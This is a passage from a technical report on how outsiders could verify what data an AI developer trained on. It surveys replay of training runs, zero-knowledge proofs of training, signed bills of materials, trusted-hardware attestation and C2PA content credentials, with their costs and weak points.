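Replay would only partly help Mestre. If Anthropic had kept such records, an auditor could search the declared data for the Copenhagen team's wording and check that the record was broadly complete, but could still miss a single undeclared use of the team's files. Anthropic would also need records for the reinforcement learning that followed pretraining. The Training Witnesses program might be adaptable to that stage because it logs data as the model uses it and doesn't need a dataset fixed in advance, but Liu and Sharma haven't shown that this works.

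Customers who use a model only through a company's website can't calculate the fingerprint of its weights, so they would have to rely on a regulator or auditor with access to the model. A verifier also can check only the runs it knows about, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't reveal a model the developer has never disclosed. To find secret runs, Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save traces of the weights in their memory, and that inspectors examine a random sample of the chips. That system wouldn't cover small training runs or chips already sold without the necessary security features.

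## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer that has its training run replayed must let someone else handle its data, and the verifier can still miss a small undeclared addition to the data. A zero-knowledge proof would in principle solve both problems. The developer keeps its data and weights secret and publishes a short file that anyone can check, often in under a second. A valid file shows that every update was computed correctly. The obstacle is the computing power needed to make the file, and nobody has yet made one for the pretraining of a large language model.

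### What the proof establishes

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined the idea formally in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The developer publishes *c*₁, a commitment to its dataset *D*, and *c*₂, a commitment to the final weights *W*. Write *P* for the training program, *r* for the random seed and Com for the commitment function. The proof shows that the developer knows a *D*, a *W* and an *r* for which all of these hold:

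Com(*D*) = *c*₁

Com(*W*) = *c*₂

*W* = *P*(*D*, *r*)

In words, these committed weights result from running this program on this committed dataset.

The proof must be sound, meaning that a developer has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. If the developer trained on even one document that isn't in *D*, the last line is false and the check will almost certainly fail. Replaying a small sample of the updates would probably miss that document.

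If the program starts from random weights and reads only *D*, the proof also shows that *D* is all the data the run used. A developer could then support an exclusion claim by proving that a particular file is not in *D*, and therefore that the model never trained on it. This would not rule out training on reworded copies of the file.

The proof also has to be zero-knowledge, so that the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Cryptographers test this by asking whether a program that has never seen *D* or *W* could write a transcript that looks just like a real one. If it could, the real transcript can't contain anything useful about them. (The program gets the verifier's random questions in advance. A real developer doesn't, so it can't cheat the same way.)

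### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A verifier can check a product much faster than it can calculate one. Suppose a developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*:

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

After the developer has fixed *C*, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying *B* by them gives (17, 23), and multiplying *A* by the result gives (63, 143). Multiplying *C* by the same two numbers also gives (63, 143), so *C* passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, multiplying *C* would have given (63, 145), and the check would have failed. For two matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million.

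Here the verifier sees all three matrices. Zero-knowledge systems use a similar check, called sumcheck, that works on commitments instead. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, sumcheck reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds of random questions and answers, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. At the end, the developer only has to open the commitment at one random point. For functions that aren't simple sums, such as square roots, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The developer can also derive the questions by hashing its own earlier answers, so no verifier has to be present to ask them.

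### Why training is harder to prove than an answer

A model produces an answer through forward passes, each of which turns text into probabilities for the next token. In a system that Xia and colleagues review, proving one forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds. A training update also includes a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and a step that changes them. A training run repeats these steps thousands or millions of times.

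The developer also has to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, according to Xia and colleagues. The software can do this on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory only because it handles one layer of the model at a time.

Rounding causes another problem. AI chips store numbers with only a few digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a chip that keeps three digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The quick matrix check adds numbers in a different order from the chip, so it would reject honest work.

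Most systems avoid this by converting the model's numbers to whole numbers on a fixed scale. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one that AI chips normally run. A developer has to either train with the converted numbers, so that the proof applies to its actual model, or accept a small mismatch.

### Kaizen: one running proof

Garg and colleagues developed zero-knowledge proofs of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that extends the method to deep neural networks.

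Kaizen makes a proof for each training update that also covers all earlier updates. The proof for update 500 shows that the update was correct and that a valid proof exists for update 499, which in turn covers update 498, and so on back to the start. The verifier therefore needs only the latest proof, and its size and checking time don't depend on the number of updates.

The test model was VGG-11, an image recognition network with about 10 million weights, and each update used 16 images. According to published figures collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), making the proof takes 882 seconds per update, or about 15 minutes, and checking it takes 0.13 seconds. The proof is 1.63 megabytes.

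The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used to test replay had 18,000 updates. Proving that many updates one after another, at VGG-11's 15 minutes each, would take about 188 days. GPT-2 would take far longer, because it has 12 times as many weights as VGG-11 and processed half a million tokens per update.

Later systems are faster, mostly because they prove less. In fine-tuning, for example, a developer can freeze the original weights and train only a few small added matrices, called adapters. VeriLoRA, one of the systems Xia and colleagues compare, proves one step of this training in 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is still about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 18,000 steps would take 25 to 52 days on one processor.

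### Proving the result instead of every update

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to cheat that a proof of every update doesn't prevent. A developer can train many models with different random seeds, keep the one with the bias it wants, and give a valid proof for that one. In the paper's experiment with 1,000 seeds, this could push up to 13.4 per cent of a model's confident predictions towards the opposite answer. Choi and colleagues' rule, which calculates the seed from the data, makes this harder, but the developer still picks one of the inputs and could try many values for it.

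Tan and colleagues ignore the route and prove where the model ended up. For some kinds of model, the data and settings determine a single best set of weights, where the loss is lowest and its gradient, or slope, is zero. If the training objective also includes a standard penalty on large weights, of strength λ, then:

distance from *W* to the best weights ≤ size of the gradient at *W* ÷ λ

With λ = 0.5 and a gradient of size 0.001, the model is at most 0.002 from the best weights. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the gradient on the committed data is that small. The work of proving this doesn't grow with the number of training updates, and by one measure the calculation to be proved was up to 246 times smaller than in a proof of the whole training run.

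This guarantee would be very useful because the best weights depend only on the declared data and the settings, so undeclared data can't have moved the model further from them than the proven distance. But the method needs a loss with a single lowest point, which ordinary language model training doesn't have. Tan and colleagues tested it on simple models, namely logistic regression and support vector machines.

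### Why a claim about the data needs its own proof

A proof of training shows that the weights came from training on *D*, but it doesn't show what *D* contains. A developer could commit to a dataset made up entirely of pirated books and still produce a valid proof. To support a claim about the contents, such as that at most 5 per cent of the data was medical, the developer has to prove that claim as well.

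Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) combine the two kinds of proof in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Their system starts from a public model and trains only adapters. The developer puts its examples in a Merkle tree, where each entry includes tags for the example's source, licence and category. The developer also commits to a manifest that lists the permitted sources and licences, the training settings, and any quotas. The proof for each training step shows that the examples came from the tree and that the update followed the manifest.

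The quotas are a separate condition. Let *n*ₜ be the number of medical examples that the developer uses in step *t*. For one pass through the data, which has *T* steps, it must also prove that:

*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*_T ≤ medical quota

In the experiments, the quota was 600 medical examples per pass, against 12,000 general ones. A developer that used 601 couldn't complete the proof. The verifier learns that the total is within the quota but not which examples the developer used.

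Making the proof took 16.8 seconds per step with small adapters and 31.2 seconds with larger ones, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. Checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. Hiding which examples were chosen added about 6 per cent to the proving time. The converted numbers made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

These timings need some caution. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so nobody can compare the times fairly with VeriLoRA's. The step counts are also inconsistent. One pass through 200,000 examples at 64 per step takes 3,125 steps, but Akgül and colleagues give times for passes of 10,000 steps.

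A more basic limitation is that the developer supplies the tags. If it labels a hospital's patient records "general", they don't count towards the medical quota, and the proof is still valid. The proof is also valid if the developer tags a book as licensed when nobody paid for it. The quota proof is weak evidence unless someone inspects the examples or the contracts.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), Siddharth Sharma's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares the training data with someone else's records instead of relying on tags. Sharma imagines a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank can't show an auditor the records without exposing its customers again, so it publishes a commitment to them. The company then proves that it trained correctly on its own committed data,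 and proves whether each item in that data is in the bank's set.

In tests on credit card data, the comparison identified every record taken from the bank's set and produced no false matches. It added 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record. But the models were very simple, with at most 23 inputs. The comparison would also presumably miss a record if the company had changed a digit in it.

The design uses one commitment to prove the training and another for the comparison, and Sharma acknowledges that nothing yet forces the two to contain the same data. A dishonest company might train on the stolen records and submit clean ones for the comparison.

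### A certified test score

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT is much faster because it certifies how a finished model scores on an auditor's test rather than proving the training, even though "PoT" stands for proof of training.

The auditor first chooses a measure, such as the average loss, and an acceptable range. The developer commits to the weights *W*, and only then does the auditor reveal the test texts *S*, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the model and proves that:

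*v* = score of the model with weights *W* on texts *S*

The auditor checks the proof and whether *v* is in the range, without seeing the weights.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The developer also needs a few minutes to commit to one of the smaller models, but can reuse that commitment for later audits.

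These times are sums of separate timings of the model's main operations on artificial numbers, not measurements of complete proofs of real models. The earlier time of 803 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model was for a text four times as long, so the time per token fell only from 0.39 to 0.26 seconds.

Suppose a developer says it fine-tuned a model on biomedical papers. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training reduced a model's loss on biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A certified loss near 1.0 would be decent evidence that the model had learned the subject. But it would not show whether the developer used licensed journals, pirated copies or patient records, because the proof doesn't involve the training data.

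The system could still help with membership inference, because an auditor could get a certified loss for a suspicious text even if the developer keeps the model's probabilities secret. It would not fix the other weaknesses of membership inference, such as the lack of a control group.

### Estimates of the cost for the largest models

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines how states could check one another's AI development. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) cite an estimate from it that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. A $100 million training run would then cost about $50 trillion.

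Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that this describes existing methods but think a different design could avoid most of the cost. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, they estimate that their design would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. They have not built it but expect a working version within about 36 months.

Their main saving is to prove only a sample of the run:

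1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model. It also proves one complete update on examples that the auditor picks at random.
2. During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer of the model at every update, and the developer publishes the hashes.
3. Devices called network taps, which the auditor installs on the cables between computers, hash the data that passes through. This stops the developer from inventing records for a run that never took place.
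4. The auditor picks an update. The developer reruns it and proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen values match the published hashes and follow from the declared calculation.

For step 4, the auditor would check 4,605 values from each large matrix product. If 1 per cent of the values are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about one in 10²⁰. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is 63 per cent. An undeclared document would probably change far more values than that in the update that used it. The greater risk is that the auditor never picks that update, a weakness the design shares with replay. The design keeps the secrecy of a zero-knowledge proof but gives up the guarantee that every update is correct.

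The 500,000-fold estimate is for proving the whole run, whereas the 2 to 10 per cent estimate is for what the developer would spend on keeping records during training and excludes making the proofs afterwards.

Those also take a lot of computation. Under the paper's assumptions for a model with 405 billion weights, proving one complete update would take 1,024 processors about seven hours. Fourteen such proofs would use about 1 per cent as much processor time as the training run. If 1 per cent of all updates were false, an auditor would need 459 proofs for a 99 per cent chance of catching one, which would take about a third as much processor time as the training. Auditors can also ask for proofs of smaller pieces, such as a single layer. With a mix of challenges, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect all the proving to take a fraction of a per cent of the training budget.

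The estimate for record-keeping rests partly on small tests:

| Extra cost during training | Result so far | Estimate for a 405-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chips give identical results every time | 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 1.6–3.3% with existing software | 0.5–1.5% with better software |
| Storing recent copies of the weights | None | Less than 0.1% |
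| Total | None | About 2–10% |

The low end of the range depends on software that doesn't exist yet, and the whole range assumes that results from eight processors will hold for thousands. The range also leaves out a common way of splitting large models across processors. Making that method repeatable with current software reduces the speed of communication between processors by 64 to 89 per cent.

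The design could also support claims about what the data contains. Before training, the developer could promise that a public classifier, a program that sorts texts, would flag no more than a stated share of the data. The developer would then prove the classifier's results on a random sample. With 10,000 examples, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that the flagged share of the whole dataset was at most 1.2 percentage points above that of the sample. Anyone could inspect the classifier, unlike the developer's tags in Verifiable Fine-Tuning, but it would make some mistakes.

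### Thirteen open problems

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen problems that researchers still have to solve:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | A shortcut for checking matrix products despite rounding; a cheaper proof of each multiplication and addition; a proof of the backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic |
| Repeatable results | A fast, repeatable version of attention, the operation that relates words to one another; exact descriptions of how each type of chip rounds |
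| Independent evidence | A network tap with an open design that is fast enough; a way to match network traffic to the model's numbers; a view of traffic inside each computer; a way to tell hardware errors from tampering |
| Other kinds of training | Mixture-of-experts models; reinforcement learning; runs across several data centres |
| Software | A converter from ordinary training code to the formal description that the proof uses |

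They consider the backward pass the riskiest part. Kaizen proved backward passes for a model with 10 million weights, but it used converted numbers rather than the chips' own arithmetic. Nobody has proved a backward pass in that arithmetic for a language model with even a million weights. If that turns out to be impossible, the design will have to change.

Chips occasionally make silent errors, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a very large training run would have roughly 100 to 1,000 of them. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would therefore accuse honest developers, but tolerating a few mismatches would let dishonest developers pass off fraud as hardware errors.

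The current design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, send each token through a few of many smaller networks, and the proof would also have to cover the choice of networks. Reinforcement learning is as difficult here as it is for replay, because the developer can't commit in advance to answers the model hasn't written yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that each answer follows from the committed model and a committed random seed, and starting with tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics and code. If another trained model produces the score, that model's training would also need a proof.

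## Signed records and trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the verifier to trust anyone, but it takes the developer far more computing power than a signed record. To make a signed record, an organisation or a chip records what goes into the training run and what comes out, then signs the list. The verifier has to trust that organisation or chip.

### Bills of materials for models

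Software companies can give customers a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. A customer who hears of a flaw in one component can then look up which programs contain it. An AI bill of materials also lists the datasets, starting weights and settings used to train a model.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that writes these lists automatically. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and its settings. The platform runs the training on its own machines, hashes the input and output files, and signs the list with its own key. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the record and whether a particular file is the one it lists. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

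The platform can attest to the training run because developers can't run their own code on it, which they might otherwise use to falsify the list or avoid it altogether. But the prototype supports only a few fixed kinds of training on tables and images, so developers can't use it to train a chatbot. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version.

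In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) focus on the downstream user. Their record lists the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and details of the run, such as its start and end times. It also contains the hash of the finished model file, so nobody can pass the record off as another model's.

Before a company lets the model onto its systems, an automatic gate checks the signature and hashes and scans the files for malicious code. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the model. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signature and comes in a file format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and reports what is missing. The paper proposes this gate but reports no results, so nobody knows how many bad models it would catch or how many good ones it would hold up.

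### What a signature adds to a record

Suppose that a company called Example AI fine-tunes a model for customer service and publishes this record:

```
Model file        SHA-256 3f9a...
Starting model    SHA-256 77b0...
Training data     forum-posts-v3, SHA-256 b71c...
Training code     version 8e02...
Settings          3 passes, learning rate 0.0001
Description       "Public forum posts. No chatbot conversations."
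Signed by         Example AI
```

A bank that wants to use the model hashes the file it downloaded and gets 3f9a, the hash listed in the record. It then checks the signature with Example AI's public key and finds it valid. The bank now knows that Example AI signed this record, that nobody has altered it since, and that it belongs to this model file. It doesn't know whether Example AI trained the model on file b71c, or whether that file contains chatbot conversations. Safe Chain could have put a valid signature on its invented drug pedigrees, and a signature on a photograph or video has the same limitation.

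The record is stronger evidence if the signer ran the training itself:

| Line in the record | If the developer signs | If the platform that ran the training signs |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | The file hasn't changed since the developer signed | This run also produced the file |
| Training data | The developer says it used this file | The run used this file |
| Description | The developer's word | Still the developer's word |

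If forum users had pasted chatbot conversations into their posts, the platform would hash them with everything else without detecting them. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would also accept biased or deliberately poisoned data if its format was valid. Anyone who stole the platform's signing key could sign records of runs that never took place.

Records compiled after training are weaker still. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe a tool called ALOHA that builds bills of materials from the information developers publish with their models. If a developer described its training falsely, the tool would copy the false description into the bill.

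### A chip as the observer

A large developer is unlikely to hand its data to an outside platform and give up its own training code. A trusted execution environment lets the developer use its own code while a protected part of the processor monitors the training. The processor keeps its signing key in hardware, whereas the Training Witnesses program hides its keys in scrambled software.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how somebody elsewhere can check such a machine, a process called remote attestation. When the maker manufactures the processor, it builds in secret numbers from which the processor derives a private signing key. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The process then has four steps:

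1. **Measure the code.** As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control to it, from the lowest layer up to the training program. These hashes are called measurements.
2. **Run it.** The program runs in memory that the processor encrypts with a new key each time. The machine's owner can't read this memory or change it unnoticed.
3. **Sign the result.** The program passes the processor the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The processor signs a report containing these hashes and the measurements.
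4. **Check the report.** The verifier uses the maker's certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine processor, and compares the measurements with those of the software it expected.

For the last step, the verifier has to know what the measurements should be. If the developer publishes the source code and anyone who compiles it gets an identical program, the verifier can compile it and calculate the expected hash. Otherwise, the report shows only that the machine ran some fixed software, which might produce false records.

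The verifier also has to check the code for loopholes. Trask and colleagues give the example of a machine that allows remote logins. An administrator could log in and change the program after the processor had signed its report.

### PAL\*M and the problem of large datasets

*Laminator* (2024), by Duddu, Gunn and Asokan, used attestation to support claims about a model's data and training. It relied on Intel's SGX, which protects a single program on an ordinary processor. But training a language model requires graphics processors (GPUs), and the dataset is often too large for SGX's protected memory.

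The three researchers and two colleagues tackled both problems in a later system. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine with its own operating system, with Nvidia's H100, a GPU that can produce its own signed report.

The dataset can stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could tamper with it. If PAL\*M hashed the whole dataset first and read it later, the owner could swap records in between. It therefore hashes each record at the moment the program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, so the combined hash has to come out the same in any order. PAL\*M achieves this by turning each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a number and multiplying the numbers:

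fingerprint = h(*d*₁, 1) × h(*d*₂, 2) × … × h(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the records, h is a function that turns a record and its position into a number, and "mod *q*" means the remainder after dividing by *q*, a prime number of about 600 digits.

If *q* is 101 and three records have the values 7, 20 and 33, their product is 4,620 in any order, and dividing it by *q* leaves a remainder of 75. If the owner replaces the third record with one whose value is 34, the product is 4,760 and the remainder is 13. The program updates the remainder as it goes, so it needs very little memory. Including the records' positions in the calculation exposes an owner who supplies the right records in the wrong places.

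The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For programs that read only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree instead.

They report an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations. Two of their own results are slightly higher, at 11.2 and 11.4 per cent, and they calculate overhead as a share of the total time. This table shows how much longer each job took than the same job without PAL\*M's measurements:

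| Job | Data and model | Data in protected memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset statistics | BookCorpus, about 74 million records of text from unpublished novels | 0.02% | 74% |
| Training | GPT-2 (124 million weights) on BookCorpus | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Phi-4-Mini (3.8 to 8 billion weights) on about 52,000 instructions with answers | 0.1–0.2% | 1–2% |
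| Scoring on a multiple-choice test | The same three models | 1–3% | 8–13% |

Measuring a record on disk takes about 2.4 milliseconds, regardless of what the program then does with it. This is much longer than counting the record's words takes, but far shorter than fine-tuning, which took roughly 200 to 400 milliseconds per record. Measuring ten billion documents would take 278 days on one processor core, or less than seven hours on a thousand cores. A developer has to calculate the statistics only once for each dataset.

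These figures leave out the cost of the protected mode itself, because the comparison runs used it too.

### Attesting that 8 per cent of the text is German

PAL\*M could support a claim about composition without revealing the data. Suppose that a developer says 8 per cent of its training text is German. It agrees with a regulator on a public program that identifies the language of each document and counts the tokens. The developer runs this program and its training in trusted execution environments, which produce four kinds of signed report:

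| Report | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Dataset a1 | German: 8% of tokens |
| Preparation | Dataset a1 | Dataset b2, split into tokens |
| Training | Dataset b2, random starting weights | Model c3 |
| Answer | Model c3, a customer's question | The answer |

The codes stand for hashes. The regulator follows them from one report to the next and learns what share of the text is German without seeing the text or the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues define a report for each of these steps, although they don't test a language count.

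This chain would provide two kinds of evidence that replaying a sample of the run can't. The training report includes the measurement of the training program, so the regulator can check that the program reads no other data, which supports an exhaustiveness claim. The answer report shows which model the company used to answer the customer.

A claim about where documents came from is harder to support than a claim about their language. The program can detect German from the text, but it usually has to rely on the developer's labels to identify a document's source. Those labels can be false, as can the tags in Verifiable Fine-Tuning.

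An auditor could also search for particular texts this way. Trask and colleagues have shown that two parties can both load secret material onto one protected machine. In their pilot, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered unpublished safety test questions from the industry group MLCommons on a single H100. The setup was designed to keep the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

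In the enzyme dispute, Mestre could have submitted his team's files for a near-duplicate search of Anthropic's training data without either side seeing the other's data. But the result would apply to Claude only if Anthropic had also trained Claude in a trusted execution environment. Nobody can produce a training report for a run that has already finished on ordinary machines.

### When the developer owns the machine

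Trusted execution environments are designed to protect customers from the company whose computers they rent. But a developer making a claim about its training data may own the computers. PAL\*M's design assumes that the owner controls the disks and all the ordinary software, but it excludes physical attacks on the hardware. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated this kind of protection.

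This is a serious gap, because a developer with its own data centre can tamper with the hardware for as long as it likes. If it extracted just one signing key, it could sign reports for training runs that never happened. Training in another company's data centre would reduce the risk if that company had no stake in the result.

In the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that hardware for checking AI developers doesn't have to be impossible to break into, as long as break-ins leave traces. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. Inspectors would have to visit the machines to look for these traces, so attestation wouldn't replace physical inspection. Ansari concludes that using trusted execution environments to check AI developers still requires research and development.

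The verifier must also trust the chip maker to protect its secrets, to issue certificates only for genuine chips, and to write honest low-level software, which outsiders can't inspect. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable. The low-level software is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to deceive one of them. The cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to cheat.

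That argument is less convincing if the developer also owns the cloud or designs the chips. In the Gemini pilot, the model ran in Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model. Trask and colleagues disclose both limitations, and say that AVERI, an AI evaluation institute that took part, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. This was a reasonable compromise for a first test between cooperating partners, but a regulator investigating Google would need a more independent check.

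### From one GPU to thousands

Protected GPUs can now share a job within a single machine, although Ansari's April 2026 survey, citing an earlier paper, says they can't yet share one. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights on eight protected Nvidia B200s. Each training step took 11 to 13 per cent longer than in normal mode, because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they sent one another. Using a number format with half as many bits to speed up the 41-billion-weight model raised the slowdown to 24 per cent.

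Asad and Grunseid measured speed but not attestation time, and they didn't test whether the protection held. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, studied attestation on Nvidia's newer B300s. GPUs in protected groups of four passed the checks, but the researchers ran calculations only on groups of two. They also found that the signed evidence leaves out the software that sets up the connections between GPUs and the tables that control where data travels. The machine's owner controls both, so a verifier still has to trust part of the system without signed evidence. Both papers come from companies that sell this kind of protection, although Yin and Wang openly report the gap.

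The survey's conclusion still holds for the largest models, whose training takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs across many machines. In protected mode, a GPU has to exchange data with the network through the main processor, which is slower than doing so directly. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the slowdown. Chantasantitam and colleagues used one H100 and leave training across several machines to future research. Trask and colleagues name large clusters as their next step.

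For now, attestation is therefore practical for fine-tuning a model that fits on one machine, but not for pretraining a leading model. A bank could get good evidence of the data a supplier used to fine-tune an open model, but not of the data used to pretrain it.

### Signatures that have to last

A copyright case may reach court years after the training run, and by then the signature on a record may no longer be secure. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

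Outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on training records. If they do, anyone who learned to exploit them might forge a record with any date. A court in 2035 couldn't tell from the signature alone whether a record came from 2026 or the previous week. A developer could also disown a genuine record by calling it a forgery.

Developers can protect old records if they act before forgery becomes possible. They can have the original signers sign the records again with a newer method, or publish each record's hash in a public log that many people copy. People could later use the log to show that the record existed before anyone could have forged it, provided the hash function was still secure.

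Replacing the cryptography in chips is harder. Ansari notes that when a method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. PAL\*M's fingerprint is also a weak point, because its security depends on a mathematical problem, the discrete logarithm, being hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve it, which is one reason for the post-quantum standards. Someone who could solve it might find a different dataset with the same fingerprint, and the processor's signature would then be valid for both datasets.

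Newer signature methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use. A record that has to last for decades would be safer with two signatures based on different mathematics, because a forger would have to break both.

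## Content credentials: provenance records attached to individual files

A content credential is a signed record attached to a single file, such as a photograph, that lists the file's origin and later changes. A developer can sign a record of its whole dataset without knowing where each file came from. If every file on the web had a content credential, the developer could count how many of its training images came from cameras and how many from AI image generators.

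Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021 to write a common standard for these records. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026, according to C2PA. The standard is mainly for people who want to know how the pictures and videos they see online were made.

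### What a credential contains

C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (version 2.3, 2026) calls a credential a manifest and divides it into assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are statements about the file, such as when a camera took the picture. The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the signature covers the claim. If someone alters an assertion, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they alter the claim too, the signature fails.

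One assertion contains a hash of the file, so nobody can move a credential from one photograph to another unnoticed. Other assertions list the files used to make it, called ingredients. Each ingredient can have its own manifest, which lets a reader trace the file's history back several steps.

A certificate links the signer's public key to a name. C2PA publishes a list of certificate issuers it trusts. Since version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2024, this list has been intended for hardware and software, so the signer is normally a camera or a program rather than the photographer. A file can fail the check because its certificate is untrusted, even if the signature is valid and the file's hash matches, as in a sample report in C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*.

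### One photograph from camera to website

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a Nikon camera. According to Nikon's manual, the camera imports a certificate from the company's online service and can record the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer. The camera hashes the picture and signs the manifest.

At home, the photographer crops the picture and brightens it. The camera's hash doesn't match the new file, so the editing program writes a second manifest:

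```
Ingredient    flood.jpg, with the camera's manifest
Actions       opened; cropped; brightness adjusted
File hash     SHA-256 c40e...
Signed by     the editing program
```

Anyone who relies on this record has to trust the editing program as well as the camera. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that an attacker who took over such a program could sign any image. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust the program by showing that the published picture is the signed original with only permitted changes, such as cropping. An early system needed about five minutes to prove this for an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Balan and colleagues cite a later system for blacking out parts of a picture that takes less than a second even at very high resolution.

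The photographer sends the picture to a newspaper, whose website makes a smaller copy for phones. Unless the website's software supports credentials, the copy will have either no manifest or one whose hash doesn't match. If an AI developer's crawler collects that copy, the developer gets the flood photo without a valid record of its history. Van Loon found a similar problem with photographers' names on Dutch heritage websites, where a page may show the name beside a photo but the downloaded file can lack it (van Loon and Jason, 2026, *Drupal Image Attribution and Content Credentials*).

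### AI labels, origin and permission

An AI label, a record of origin and a permission to train are different statements, although people often talk about credentials as if they had one purpose.

An image generator can label its output as the product of a trained model, and C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) gives guidance on how to do so. The label can apply to a single step in a file's history, so a real photograph with one AI retouch doesn't have to be labeled entirely artificial. According to Rijo's *Explaining IPTC metadata* (2026), Google and Meta also label AI images by reading IPTC metadata, a set of standard fields for the caption, creator, rights and source. Those fields are unsigned, so anyone can change them without leaving a trace. A developer could use either kind of label to keep AI images out of its training data or to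 estimate how many it used.

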